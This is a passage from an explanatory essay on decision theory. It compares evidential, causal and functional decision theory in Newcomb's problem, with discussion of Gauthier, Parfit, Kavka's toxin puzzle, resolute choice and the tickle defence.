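
EDT: E(U | D)

CDT: E(U | do(D))

FDT: E(U | do(R))

An EDT agent treats one-boxing as evidence about her rule, and therefore about the prediction. CDT's do operation removes this evidence by cutting the arrow from her rule, R, to her decision, D, while FDT sets the rule itself.

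Suppose the agent chooses R under all three theories. EDT calculates E(U | R) and CDT calculates E(U | do(R)). Since R has no causes in this graph, learning its value has the same effect on every other probability as setting it, and all three formulas give the same number. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* calls these versions updateless EDT and updateless CDT, because they also disregard anything the agent observes before acting, and finds that both take one box. In Newcomb's problem the agent can't see into the opaque box, so disregarding her observations makes no difference.

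The graph also suggests a way to check whether the difference has disappeared. An experimenter could find the probabilities for updateless CDT by assigning decision rules to people at random and recording how they fared, and those for updateless EDT by observing people who had acquired their rules in the usual way. If the two studies would produce the same figures, the two theories give the same advice. With the predictor who looks only at a gene, the figures would differ, because random assignment would break the link between the gene and the rule.

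The theories can still agree when the agent's rule has causes. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox, Everitt et al., 2023) draws arrows into decision rules because agents typically choose a rule based on how the game works and what rules the others are using. For example, an agent might adopt "take one box" because the predictor is accurate. If she didn't know r, she could treat her own adoption of the rule as a sign that r is high under EDT but not under CDT. But in the standard case she already knows r, so she learns nothing more about it from adopting the rule.

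In these graphs, a decision rule governs what the agent does, whereas she can adopt a principle and then act against it. Adoption therefore needs its own variable, with an arrow to the rule. In the standard case, the predictor reads which principle she has adopted. Another predictor might read the rule she will in fact follow, lapses included. If it does so with 99 per cent accuracy and f is 0.95, the probability of a full box after adopting "take one box" is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.941, and adopting that principle is worth $941,050. Adopting "take both" is worth $59,950.

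The three theories agree on these figures too, because adoption causes the rule and the rule causes the reading. But fidelity now matters, since if f is 0.5, her principle doesn't help predict what she will do, and the two principles are worth the same.

The theories can still disagree when the agent chooses a rule instead of an act. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins, updateless CDT recommends defecting, whereas updateless EDT and FDT recommend cooperating. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* models the twins as two agents with identical source code. In CDT, changing one agent's rule is a physical event in that agent, so the twin's rule stays the same. In FDT, it is a logical change to what the code produces wherever it runs, so the twin's rule changes too. EDT needs neither notion, because one twin's rule is evidence about the other's either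 way. A predictor who examines the agent after she adopts her principle differs from a twin, because the examination lets her principle physically affect the forecast.

### Planning to switch

If the predictor rewards a principle, perhaps the agent can collect both the million and the thousand by adopting the principle "plan to take one box, then take both once the predictor has filled the boxes". When the predictor examines her, she does plan to take one box, so it may seem that the predictor will put the million in the box.

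An accurate output-reader won't be fooled, because this principle yields taking both. With r = 0.99 and f = 0.95, adopting it is worth $10,950, the same as adopting "take both". The clause about planning adds no value, because the predictor does not reward plans.

The trick would work on a predictor who looked only at the agent's current plan. She would then have a 0.99 probability of finding the million and a 0.95 probability of taking the visible $1,000 as well, for a total of $990,950. That is $900 more than she would get by adopting "take one box". (It is doubtful that anyone can sincerely plan to do something while following a principle that tells her to abandon the plan, but that is a doubt about the agent's psychology and not about the arithmetic.)

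Between these cases is a predictor who reads principles but can sometimes be fooled by this one. Let e be the probability that it mistakes the switching principle for "take one box". Adopting the switching principle is better than adopting "take one box" only if

e × 1,000,000 + 950 > 990,050

e > 0.9891

So the predictor would have to mistake a switcher for a one-boxer almost as often as it correctly recognizes a real one-boxer. An accurate predictor can tell them apart, which is also why the agent can't exploit the small premium that the first formula gives to low fidelity. An agent who adopts "take one box" and later strays may collect $1,001,000, but one who plans to stray from the outset has adopted the switching principle, and an accurate predictor will treat her as a switcher.

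### Adoption and binding

An agent who binds herself to one-box has no later choice to make, so f is 1 and the predictor can only find that she will one-box. If r is 0.99, she can expect $990,000, whether the predictor reads her principle or the rule she will really follow. *Resolving Newcomb's Problem Perfect Predictor Case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a simple example in which the agent submits a program to play for her and the predictor reads the code. The post argues that one-boxers and two-boxers would agree on submitting a program that takes one box.

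A two-boxer can recommend that an agent bind herself without conceding anything about the choice at the boxes, because a bound agent makes no choice there. Adopting a principle is harder for a two-boxer to accommodate, because it leaves the agent free to choose at the boxes.

Whether a plan is useful to an agent who isn't bound by it depends on what the payoff responds to. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, discuss a case in which Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. She likes apple, but will be expelled from the Garden if she takes infinitely many pieces. Whatever she does about the others, she is better off taking the piece in front of her, so if her present choice has no influence on her later ones, she takes them all and is expelled. If she could bind herself to taking the first million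 pieces and no more, she would stay in the Garden with plenty of apple. A plan that she can revise doesn't help her, because after a million pieces she has the same reason to take another.

Eve's plan is useless because her expulsion depends on the pieces she takes. By contrast, an agent who adopts "take one box" benefits because the predictor reads her before she can stray. Small lapses also matter much more for Eve. Arntzenius and colleagues note that if she has the same independent chance of taking each later piece, however tiny, she is certain to take infinitely many. An agent who strays half the time still does far better with "take one box" if the predictor responds to her principles.

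Arntzenius and colleagues do find a use for intentions that fall short of binding. In a footnote they describe Fred, who must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. He can't bind himself, but he may be able to make this more likely by forming an intention at the start. They think he is irrational if he has that ability and doesn't use it. Fred's intention is close to adoption as defined here, since it influences his later behaviour without guaranteeing it.

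Is an agent who can't bind herself less than fully rational? Arntzenius and colleagues say that she isn't. Situations like Eve's punish her for an inability, not for a mistake. Schwarz is somewhat sympathetic to the stronger view that ideally rational agents need a capacity for binding. (He attributes this view to Arntzenius and colleagues, but they explicitly deny that lacking the capacity is a deficiency in rationality.)

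Meacham distinguishes two possible meanings of "binding". An agent might have extra options, each of which takes her directly to the outcome of some course of action, or she might have extra willpower, so that she always does what she planned. He argues that Arntzenius and colleagues must mean extra options, because willpower would not help an agent who always obeys a standard decision theory. If she carried out a plan to act against the theory, she would no longer always obey it.

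Meacham's argument raises a difficulty for the fourth assumption, that adoption is a real option. A CDT agent who is certain to do whatever CDT recommends at the boxes can perhaps accept "take one box" in some sense, but accepting it will not influence what she does. If the predictor reads only which principle she has accepted, she still gains by accepting it. If the predictor reads the rule she will follow, it finds two-boxing whichever principle she accepts, and each principle is worth $11,000 to her. She would then pay up to $979,000 for a way to bind herself to taking one box.

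*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) counts this as a disadvantage of CDT, because a causal agent has to pay just to have fewer options. An FDT agent facing an accurate predictor acts as she would have wanted to commit herself to act, without paying to bind herself. In Newcomb's problem she already expects $990,000, so binding herself would gain her nothing. The three theories therefore agree most firmly when adopting the principle changes what the agent will do, or when the predictor responds only to whether she has adopted it.

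### Burgess's two stages

Burgess (2004), in *The Newcomb problem*, treats Newcomb's problem as a common-cause problem with two stages. The first stage ends when the predictor has gained the information it will use, which may be well before it makes a forecast or fills a box. During this stage, the agent can influence whether the million goes into the opaque box, and Burgess says she should commit herself to one-boxing. In the second stage, she can no longer influence what goes into the box, and he holds that the evidence supports two-boxing.

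For an agent deciding before the prediction, Burgess's advice matches the calculation with r and f, and nobody in the dispute needs to reject it. His advice for the later stage is more contentious. He argues that the usual figures in favour of one-boxing rest on hypothetical evidence. An agent calculates an expected $990,000 for one-boxing by assuming that she has the evidence her own one-boxing would provide, but while she is deliberating she hasn't yet one-boxed. If she uses only the evidence she actually has, her confidence that the box is full is the same for both options, and the expected value of two-boxing is $1,000 higher.

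This will not persuade an evidential decision theorist, who evaluates each option by the evidence that taking it would provide. Burgess's restriction to actual evidence therefore assumes much of what the two sides disagree about. His recommendation for the early stage avoids this problem because it relies only on the agent's influence over what the predictor learns.

In a later paper, *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence* (2012), Burgess compares Newcomb's problem with the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. In the puzzle, a person will receive $1,000,000 from a billionaire if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day but do no lasting harm. By the afternoon she will already have been paid or not, so drinking it will gain her nothing. Burgess takes both problems to show that a person can have a reason to intend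 to do something without having a reason to do it.

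## If it was rational to adopt a principle, is it rational to act on it?

Suppose an agent has adopted "take one box", a predictor with 99 per cent reading accuracy has examined her, and the boxes are now in front of her. She can be 99 per cent confident that the opaque box is full. On a causal calculation, keeping to her principle is worth $990,000 and breaking it $991,000. All three theories recommended adopting the principle, but that doesn't yet give her a reason to leave the $1,000 behind. She needs a further premise linking whether it was rational to adopt the principle to whether it is rational to act on it. Philosophers have argued about that premise for decades, often using examples that involve promises, bombs and poison.

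### Gauthier's argument

The philosopher David Gauthier wanted to show that self-interested people have reason to keep their agreements. Someone who breaks an agreement whenever it pays will find, if others can tell what she is like, that nobody makes agreements with her. It is therefore better for her to be trustworthy. Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, describes Gauthier's view as a revision of the ordinary theory of self-interest. A person should maximize the benefit she gets from her dispositions, not from her acts one by one, and an act is rational if it results from a disposition that is best for her. Gauthier set out the view in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) and developed it in a paper of 1989, "In the Neighbourhood of the Newcomb-Predictor". For an agent who is disposed to follow the principle she adopted, the argument runs:

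1. A disposition is rational if the agent can expect to do at least as well with it as with any alternative.
2. An act is rational if it expresses a rational disposition.
3. The disposition to take one box has the highest expected payoff.
4. So it is rational to take one box.

Premise 3 is true before the prediction, but the argument doesn't specify a time. As Greene restates Gauthier's proposal, an agent should carry out the later acts in a plan if following the plan maximizes expected utility at some earlier time. The agent should take one box if that time is before the examination, but both if it is five minutes before she reaches for the boxes.

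MacIntosh (1991), in *Preference's Progress*, turns this gap into an objection. In Gauthier's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players shape their own characters, inspect each other's, and then act. A disposition to cooperate with similar people is useful until the other player has chosen. After that, it only makes its owner cooperate, which lowers her payoff. The best disposition at that point is to defect, so premise 2 now supports defecting. Similarly, the principle "take one box" brings in no more money once the examination is over.

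Gauthier could answer that a disposition the agent was going to drop would not have won the other player's cooperation, so she needs one that lasts. MacIntosh replies that a disposition she cannot drop would cause her to cooperate without making it rational to do so. He proposes instead that she change her preferences. If she came to value taking one box for its own sake, and valued it at more than $1,000, one-boxing would maximize her expected utility even under CDT. But she would no longer be the agent of the standard case, who cares only about money.

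### Parfit's bombs

Derek Parfit accepted that it can be rational to acquire a disposition, but denied that this makes it rational to act on it. In his main example, two people live on a desert island and can see each other's dispositions. One becomes a threat-fulfiller, hoping to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to explode a bomb. The other makes himself a threat-ignorer, because that is his only way to stay free. Then the threat-fulfiller has a momentary lapse and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Premise 2 implies that it is rational for the threat-ignorer to refuse and die.

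Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion and later revised his view. Parfit distinguishes three versions of it:

- (A) It is rational to act on a disposition if one acquired it because one reasonably believed that this would make one's life go better.
- (B) It is rational to act on a disposition if one has reason to believe that acquiring it did make one's life go better.
- (C) It is rational to act on a disposition if one has reason to believe that having it is making one's life go better now.

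In the original story, version (B) does not imply that the threat-ignorer should refuse to hand over the coconut, because he has just learned that his disposition was a mistake. Parfit therefore changes the story. Without the disposition, the man would have died some time ago, and a rescue party has just landed, so handing over the coconut would soon set him free. Acquiring the disposition has still done him more good than harm, so (B) implies that he should refuse and be blown to pieces.

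The three versions can also be applied to an agent whose boxes have already been filled:

| Version | Original bomb story | Story with the rescue party | "Take one box", after the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) | Refuse and die | Refuse and die | Take one box |
| (B) | No need to refuse | Refuse and die | Take one box |
| (C) | No need to refuse | No need to refuse | Take both |

Only (C) avoids recommending that someone die for a coconut, and (C) no longer supports one-boxing. Parfit says much the same about promises. Being trustworthy benefits a person while she negotiates an agreement, but not when she could break it quickly and in secret.

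Greene reports another revision, from 1993, under which an agent should follow a plan only if following it leaves her better off than if she had never committed to it. One-boxing passes this test, since the agent can expect $990,000, compared with $11,000 if she had adopted "take both". Carrying out a failed threat usually doesn't pass, because the agent would have done better if she had never threatened anyone. However, the threat-ignorer in Parfit's second story also seems to pass. He dies now because he refuses, but he would have died sooner without his disposition.

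A defender of Gauthier might try to narrow premise 2 instead. Parfit adapts another case from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so threats no longer work on him. While insane, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. The robber saw him take the drug and needs no further proof of his madness, so burning them achieves nothing. On Gauthier's view, burning them is still rational because it results from a disposition that was worth having.

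On a narrower premise, an act would be rational if the disposition behind it was worth having because others expected that very act. This excludes burning the manuscripts and still covers one-boxing, since the predictor fills the box because it expects the agent to take one box. But it also covers refusing the coconut, since the threat-ignorer's disposition was useful because it led the other man to expect refusals.

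In *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, Chappell retells the bomb story on LessWrong, where many readers thought that people should act on the dispositions they would wish to have. One commenter replies that the decision theories popular there are designed for a world that responds to what an agent would do, not to why she would do it. That is a fair answer to another of Chappell's examples, a demon who tortures people for being too rational, because the demon is a content-reader. It doesn't answer the bomb story, because the man with the bomb normally responds to what his neighbour would do and makes a mistake this time.

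### Is the act only a side effect?

In his work on nuclear deterrence, Gauthier also defended the view that if it was rational to adopt a principle, it is rational to act on it. Intending to retaliate may prevent an attack, so it may be rational to form that intention even if retaliating after deterrence failed would be pointless and suicidal. Gauthier argued that anyone who accepts a deterrent policy cannot consistently reject the actions it requires, so retaliating would be rational too. David Lewis agreed that forming the intention could be rational but denied that this made retaliating rational.

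Parfit sides with Lewis. The policy works because of the intention, and the retaliation is only an unwelcome side effect of having that intention. Someone can accept a policy knowing that it has bad side effects without thinking those effects are good. By the same reasoning, the agent can be glad she adopted "take one box", expect that she will therefore leave $1,000 behind, and still regard leaving it as a mistake.

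Whether Parfit's reply works against a one-boxer depends on what counts as a side effect. One-boxing does not help cause the million to be in the box, even if the predictor looked for the rule that the agent would really follow. Evidential and functional decision theorists don't claim otherwise. The act matters to evidential theorists because of what it indicates, and to functional theorists because of what depends on the same decision function. Parfit's reply is effective against Gauthier, who needs a reason to perform acts that he concedes are worse for the agent, but it doesn't settle whether one-boxing is worse for her in the sense that matters.

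Gauthier also argued from a criterion, which MacIntosh (2013) summarizes in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*: the correct theory of practical rationality is the one that would best advance the aim of rationality if we obeyed it. By this criterion, Gauthier's view is correct if people who accept it do better than people who accept the standard view. Parfit answers that a belief can be useful but false. If a demon rewarded people for believing that only a man called Bertie in a pink bow tie can act rationally, they would benefit from the belief, but it would still be false.

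An early version of the argument used the standard theory to recommend switching to Gauthier's. Parfit credits Shelly Kagan with an objection to this. The two theories are incompatible, so if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false, and if the standard theory is false, its recommendation gives no reason to switch.

### Can a clear-sighted agent adopt the principle at all?

If adopting the principle is rational and acting on it isn't, an agent who understands this may be unable to adopt it. Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire pays $1,000,000 for an intention at midnight to drink a toxin the next afternoon, is the standard test. Suppose that a day of illness is as bad for the person as losing $10,000. Intending to drink and then drinking is worth $990,000 to her, and intending to drink and then not drinking is worth the full million. Kavka's reasoning can be set out as follows:

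1. Nobody can intend to do something that she is certain she won't do.
2. By the afternoon she will have been paid or not, and drinking will only make her ill.
3. She is certain that she will do what she then has most reason to do.
4. So she is certain that she won't drink, and she can't intend to.

Gauthier rejects the step from 2 and 3 to 4. He holds that in the afternoon she has most reason to drink, because drinking is the best act compatible with the commitment she made. She can foresee this at midnight, so she can form the intention and get the money. Burgess's distinction between a reason to intend and a reason to act doesn't help her form the intention, since she may have an excellent reason to intend to drink and still be unable to form that intention.

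Adopting a principle is less demanding than forming an intention, because people adopt principles they expect to break now and then. A dieter who expects to give in at one dinner in ten has still adopted a diet. It is harder to see how an agent could adopt a principle for a single occasion while certain she will break it. She might recite the principle or write it in her diary, but she would hardly be accepting it as her guide.

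A clear-sighted CDT agent knows that she will take both boxes. If adopting a principle requires some chance that she will comply with it, she seems unable to adopt "take one box". CDT, EDT and FDT would still agree that adopting it is better than adopting "take both", but they would be agreeing about an option she doesn't have.

The difficulty depends on her being certain. Suppose the predictor reads, with 99 per cent accuracy, the rule she will actually follow, and let f be the probability that she would keep to "take one box" after adopting it. The box is then full with probability 0.01 + 0.98f, and she takes the visible $1,000 with probability 1 − f. Adopting "take one box" is therefore worth

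10,000 + 980,000f + 1,000(1 − f) = 11,000 + 979,000f

Adopting "take both" and keeping to it is worth $11,000. Adopting "take one box" is worth more whenever f, the chance that the agent would keep to it, is above zero. If f is 0.1, adopting it is worth $108,900. An ordinary person can't be sure how she will behave with the boxes in front of her, so she does better to adopt "take one box". Only an agent who is certain that she will follow CDT gains nothing by adopting it.

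She might get around the problem by changing her view of rationality. Parfit considers this for the person who must intend to retaliate. He grants that if she could form a useful intention only by believing that the act would be rational, it might be in her interests to believe it. But people can't easily believe something just because the belief would be useful, so she might need hypnosis or drugs. Alternatively, she could promise to pay a friend $2,000 if she herself takes both boxes. CDT would then recommend one-boxing, and the promise would cost her nothing as long as she kept to her principle. This precaution is sensible, but it changes the payoffs, so it doesn't show that one-boxing is rational in the standard case.

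Parfit also points out that nobody who can change her dispositions can do everything that the theory of self-interest counts as rational. Acquiring the best disposition is itself a maximizing act, but if she acquires it, some of her later acts won't maximize. A CDT agent who could adopt "take one box", and would keep to it if she did, faces the same problem. Taking one box costs her $1,000, but failing to adopt the principle beforehand costs her $979,000 on average. CDT therefore recommends adopting the principle, but still counts the later act of taking one box as irrational.

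### Resolutions and plans

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen defends resolute choice. A resolute agent works out which plan is best, resolves to follow it, and later does so because she resolved to. McClennen presents this as a case for seeing rationality as "a positive capacity, not a liability". Greene compares the resolution to an anchor that the agent drops when she recognizes the best plan. When she later acts, she evaluates her options as of that earlier time, which Gauthier's argument did not specify.

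A defender of resolute choice can add that the agent at the boxes has learned nothing she didn't foresee. When she resolved to take one box, she already knew that taking both would gain her $1,000 at this point. A two-boxer will reply that the agent's situation has still changed, even though she foresaw it, because her principle can no longer influence what goes into the box, as it could before the examination.

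Greene objects that resolute choice covers too few cases. In the usual telling of Newcomb's problem, the agent first hears about the predictor when she is offered the boxes. She has made no resolution, so resolute choice recommends the same choice as CDT. This doesn't affect the standard case, where the agent knows about the examination in advance, but resolute choice implies that two people facing identical boxes should choose differently if only one of them was warned about the predictor.

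Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, give a different reason for following through. They argue that a decision is rational only if it fits with the agent's other beliefs, desires and intentions, and that it must be seen as part of a process that starts with the predictor's interview. They compare this process to a golf swing. The ball has already left when the golfer follows through, but a golfer who plans to stop her swing at contact will hit the ball badly.

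The comparison explains why it is no use planning to stop. It is less helpful about a golfer who has hit a perfect shot with every intention of following through and then feels her shoulder begin to tear. She should stop if she can. Nor does coherence always favour one-boxing. Viger and colleagues imagine a philosophy student who takes both boxes for reasons that her friends in the department applaud, and her choice fits her outlook very well. Coherence gives the agent who adopted "take one box" some reason to take one box, but she could also restore coherence by giving up the principle. (Viger and colleagues also argue that the contents of the box would have been different if she had chosen differently, which is a separate argument about causation and counterfactuals.)

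Meacham's proposal of 2010 removes the need for an actual resolution. In what he calls cohesive decision theory, an agent acts as she would have wanted to bind herself to act. She looks for the best comprehensive strategy, which assigns an act to every decision problem she might face, and evaluates it by her initial credences, the ones she would have before getting any evidence:

CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) · u(w)

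Here S is a strategy, w ranges over the ways the world might be, ic is the initial credence function and u(w) is the utility of w. Meacham leaves open whether the colon stands for an evidential or a causal relation between the strategy and the world. An agent who first heard of the predictor today can still ask which strategy she would have chosen, so the theory avoids Greene's objection to resolute choice.

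Greene finds a problem with each reading of the colon. On the evidential reading, the theory recommends not smoking in the smoking case, which he regards as a mistake. On the causal reading, the best strategy depends on whether the prediction has already happened. If it took place at noon on 1 July 2017, the agent needs a probability, prior to any evidence, that she is located before that moment, and it is hard to see what could determine it. If that probability is below about one in a thousand, the theory recommends taking both boxes, even with a nearly perfect predictor. Greene suggests that FDT may avoid this problem because it evaluates the outputs of a decision function regardless of the time.

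Underlying all these proposals is the idea that if a plan is rational to choose, it should be rational to carry out. Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, argues that an attractive form of CDT violates this principle even when the agent learns nothing unexpected along the way. He adapts an example from Arif Ahmed. The transparent box is now empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if an infallible predictor has forecast one-boxing. The agent can take one box, take both, or let a fair coin decide. The predictor can foresee that she will toss the coin but not how it will land. Before she sees what is in the opaque box, she must also bet on whether the forecast matched the number of boxes she took. A bet that it did wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it didn't wins $75 or loses $25. Her plans have these payoffs, averaged over the coin where she tosses it:

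| Plan | Forecast was one-boxing | Forecast was two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet on a match | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet on a mismatch | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet on a match | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet on a mismatch | $175 | −$25 |
| Coin, bet on a match | $75 | −$25 |
| Coin, bet on a mismatch | $125 | $25 |

In this form of CDT, an agent can rationally choose an option only if it still has the highest causal expected value supposing that she will choose it. If several options pass this test, she should choose the best of them. If she had to choose a whole plan, "one box, bet on a match" would fail. The forecast would be one-boxing if she were going to choose that plan, and "both boxes, bet on a mismatch" would then pay $175 instead of $125. The only plan that passes is to toss the coin and bet on a mismatch. The two forecasts are then equally likely, so this plan is worth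 $75.

Now suppose she makes the two choices separately. She knows that after taking one box she will bet on a match, since the predictor is infallible. Taking one box therefore passes the test, and she ends up with $125. She could not rationally carry out step by step the plan that she could rationally choose as a whole, and she does better without the power to choose a plan.

Schwarz explains the result by the options that the predictor gives the agent. An agent who can rationally intend to take one box has a full box available, but an agent who controls both choices at once can't rationally intend to take one box. People who find it obvious that a good plan must be good to carry out aren't thinking of cases in which the power to choose plans leaves them with worse options. This weakens the intuition behind resolute choice but doesn't refute resolute choice, because the example relies on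 a form of CDT that a resolute chooser would reject, and because Schwarz notes that a more permissive form, which allows any option that passes the test, avoids the violation.

### Comparing theories instead of acts

Greene treats decision theory as an experimental science. A pharmacologist tests a drug by varying it and holding other things fixed. A decision theorist can do the same in a thought experiment, but first has to decide what to vary. If she varies the act, she holds the contents of the opaque box fixed and finds that people who take both boxes get $1,000 more. If she varies the theory that people follow, the experiment starts when they adopt it, so the contents of the opaque box are among the effects. With a 99 per cent accurate predictor, people whose theory recommends one-boxing then average $990,000, compared with $11,000 for people whose theory recommends two-boxing.

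Both experiments measure causal effects, so Greene concludes that a causal theorist can endorse one-boxing without adopting EDT's conception of expected value. He prefers the experiment that varies the theory. Ignorance, weak reasoning and bad luck can all keep a person from her goals, and he finds it odd to say that her rationality can too. He therefore compares theories under idealized conditions, where agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited powers of reasoning, and nobody rewards or punishes them for their theory as such.

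Greene then counts an act as rational if the most effective theory recommends it. This is Gauthier's premise 2 with a theory in place of a disposition, and the same doubt applies to it. A trial might show that patients who take a ten-day course of pills recover sooner than patients who take none, without showing that the tenth pill does anything. Testing the tenth pill would require comparing patients who took all ten with patients who stopped at nine, which corresponds to varying the act. Greene can reply that with an accurate predictor nobody gets the benefits of a one-boxing theory while planning to leave out the last step. That is true, but it is a reason to adopt the whole theory, and it leaves open whether the last step is also rational when the agent comes to it.

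Fisher's *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* repairs what Fisher sees as important problems in Gauthier's formulation and then compares the result with CDT. Fisher thinks that intuitions give no strong reason to prefer either theory, but that the disposition-based theory should win because it better serves the purposes for which people commonly use a notion of rationality. This is a promising way to break the deadlock, but which theory is better may depend on the purpose. Someone deciding which habits to teach a child, or whom to trust, needs to assess dispositions, while someone standing in front of two boxes needs to know what to do next.

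### Two-boxing without the dominance principle

The usual case for breaking the principle is the dominance argument. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, defend two-boxing but think this argument fails, because it can be rational to choose an option that is worse in every causally independent state. In their example, an agent presses a white or a black button, with either hand, and gets the contents of the box of that colour. A predictor has put $100 in the box it expects her not to choose and nothing in the other. It is 90 per cent reliable about right-handed presses but only 50 per cent reliable about left-handed ones. Pressing with the right hand earns a $5 bonus.

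Wherever the money is, pressing a given button with the right hand pays $5 more than pressing it with the left. But right-handers find the $100 only one time in ten and average $15, while left-handers average $50. Spencer and Wells judge that the agent is rationally required to use her left hand, so they give up the dominance principle and argue for two-boxing in another way:

1. Suppose an agent is in a position to know that one option would have the best actual outcome, and would still be in that position on the supposition that she chooses it. Then she is rationally required to choose it.
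2. An agent facing Newcomb's problem is in that position with respect to taking both boxes.
3. So she is rationally required to take both boxes.

The first premise doesn't apply to the buttons. If the agent supposes that she will press the black button with her right hand, she should expect the money to be in the white box. But in Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes would get her $1,000 more than taking one, whatever she supposes about her choice. Having adopted "take one box" doesn't change this, since she knows about the extra $1,000 as well as anyone who adopted "take both".

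A one-boxer has to reject the first premise. Spencer and Wells think the most promising way to do so is one that Ahmed suggested to them. On this suggestion, what an agent objectively ought to do depends on what she would expect from each option if she knew every fact that her choice gives her no evidence about, rather than on what would actually result from it. They find this implausible. Suppose an agent can take either an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes, A and B. A reliable predictor who wants to frustrate her has put $100 in the box it expects her not to take, or $50 in each if it expects her to take the envelope. If box A in fact contains the $100, it seems that she objectively ought to take box A, but on Ahmed's suggestion she ought to take the envelope.

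This is a real drawback, though a one-boxer has probably already accepted a similar one. Schwarz's argument about the well-informed friend who would always signal "take both" relies on a very similar idea, that an agent should do what she knows to be best given the facts. Anyone who can resist that argument can also resist the first premise.

### "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers usually answer these arguments by pointing to the money:

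1. Agents who take one box predictably end up richer than agents who take both.
2. The two groups have the same goals and equally good information.
3. If one group predictably does better than another with the same goals and equally good information, its choices are more rational.
4. So one-boxing is more rational than two-boxing.

The traditional reply, associated with Allan Gibbard and William Harper and with Lewis, is that the predictor rewards irrationality. Greene thinks this misdescribes both the case and what these three philosophers meant. The predictor fills the box when it forecasts one-boxing, whether or not one-boxing is rational. A two-boxer should accept that rational agents end up poorer in this problem.

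Spencer and Wells explain why the money might not reflect the quality of the choices. One-boxers nearly always choose in a room that contains more than a million dollars, and two-boxers nearly always choose in a room that contains $1,000. People who choose badly in rich rooms will end up with more than people who choose well in poor ones. In the example with the buttons, by contrast, the room always contains $105, so the left-handers' higher earnings do show that they choose better. (Adam Bales, in a paper of 2018, also rejects the argument that two-boxing is irrational, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.)

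This reply works well against an agent who merely finds herself in a rich room. But in the standard case, the agent put herself there by adopting "take one box", and it would be strange to call that luck. The two-boxer can accept that adopting the principle was rational and still deny that acting on it is. Among agents who adopted "take one box", those who follow it average $990,000 and those who take both boxes average $991,000, so agents with the same principle do better by departing from it.

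The figures change if the predictor reads the rule an agent will actually follow. Agents who adopt "take one box" and then take both will nearly always find the opaque box empty, and they average $11,000. Two-boxers will say that, given what was in the box, each of these agents still gained $1,000 by taking both, while one-boxers will say that nobody should be proud of that choice. The two sides agree about every payoff and disagree only about premise 3.

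Paul Weirich's article in the Stanford Encyclopedia tries to reconcile the two answers by distinguishing two ways of evaluating an act. Conditional rationality takes the agent's present circumstances as given and ignores any mistakes that led to them, while nonconditional rationality takes those mistakes into account. If an agent failed to cultivate a disposition to one-box and now takes both boxes, she acts rationally given her circumstances, although a maximally rational agent wouldn't have been in them.

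The distinction is harder to accept when the agent prepared well. She made no earlier mistake, and on Weirich's account her disposition leads her to take one box freely, but the act is still irrational. She therefore acts irrationally because she prepared perfectly, and she could have foreseen this. Weirich and Parfit are both consistent, but they have to reject the idea that a fully rational life consists of rational acts. Gauthier, McClennen and Greene keep that idea, but they have to deny that an agent should always take an extra $1,000 when she knows that it is there, that she will lose nothing by taking it, and that she cares only about money.

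## What should an evidential decision theorist do when she knows her own principle?

She should take both boxes if she is certain which principle she adopted and the predictor responded to nothing else. If she remembers adopting "take one box", her act gives her no further evidence about the prediction, so she should be equally confident that the opaque box is full whether she takes one box or both. EDT then assigns each act the same value as CDT does, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. FDT may still recommend one-boxing, provided the prediction depends on what her decision function returns.

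This reasoning is an instance of the tickle defence, which evidential decision theorists developed to explain why EDT need not forbid harmless smoking.

### The smoking case

In the 1950s, the statistician R. A. Fisher urged people to take seriously the idea that a gene causes both smoking and lung cancer. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose book *The Logic of Decision* (1965) set out EDT, puts numbers on Fisher's idea in his chapter *Decision*. People with the bad version of the gene have a 0.9 chance of smoking and a 0.2 chance of cancer. For people with the good version, the chances are 0.5 and 0.01. Among people with the same version, smokers get cancer no more often than anyone else. A smoker who is 30 per cent confident that she has the bad version calculates her chance of cancer as follows:

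If she continues: (0.3 × 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.01) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.093

If she quits: (0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.01) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.025

With Jeffrey's utilities, EDT tells her to quit. Its advice changes if she learns which version she has:

| What she believes about her gene | Chance of cancer if she continues | Chance of cancer if she quits | EDT value of continuing minus quitting |
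|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent confident that it is the bad version | 0.093 | 0.025 | −1.8 |
| Certain that it is the bad version | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| Certain that it is the good version | 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.96 |

The gene causes both smoking and cancer, so once she knows whether she has it, smoking gives her no further evidence about whether she will get cancer.

Few smokers know their genes, so the tickle defence relies on something they can notice, the desire to smoke. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* explains that the name comes from treating this desire as a "tickle" that already provides all the evidence about the gene.

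The defence works only if the gene influences smoking through the desire alone. If the gene also weakened willpower, then among people with equally strong desires, those who gave in would be more likely to have it, and EDT might again recommend abstaining.

### Eells's metatickle

Newcomb's problem has no obvious tickle. Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a sophisticated agent has one anyway, because she can know her own beliefs and desires. He called this knowledge a metatickle. His argument, as Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, presents it, runs roughly as follows:

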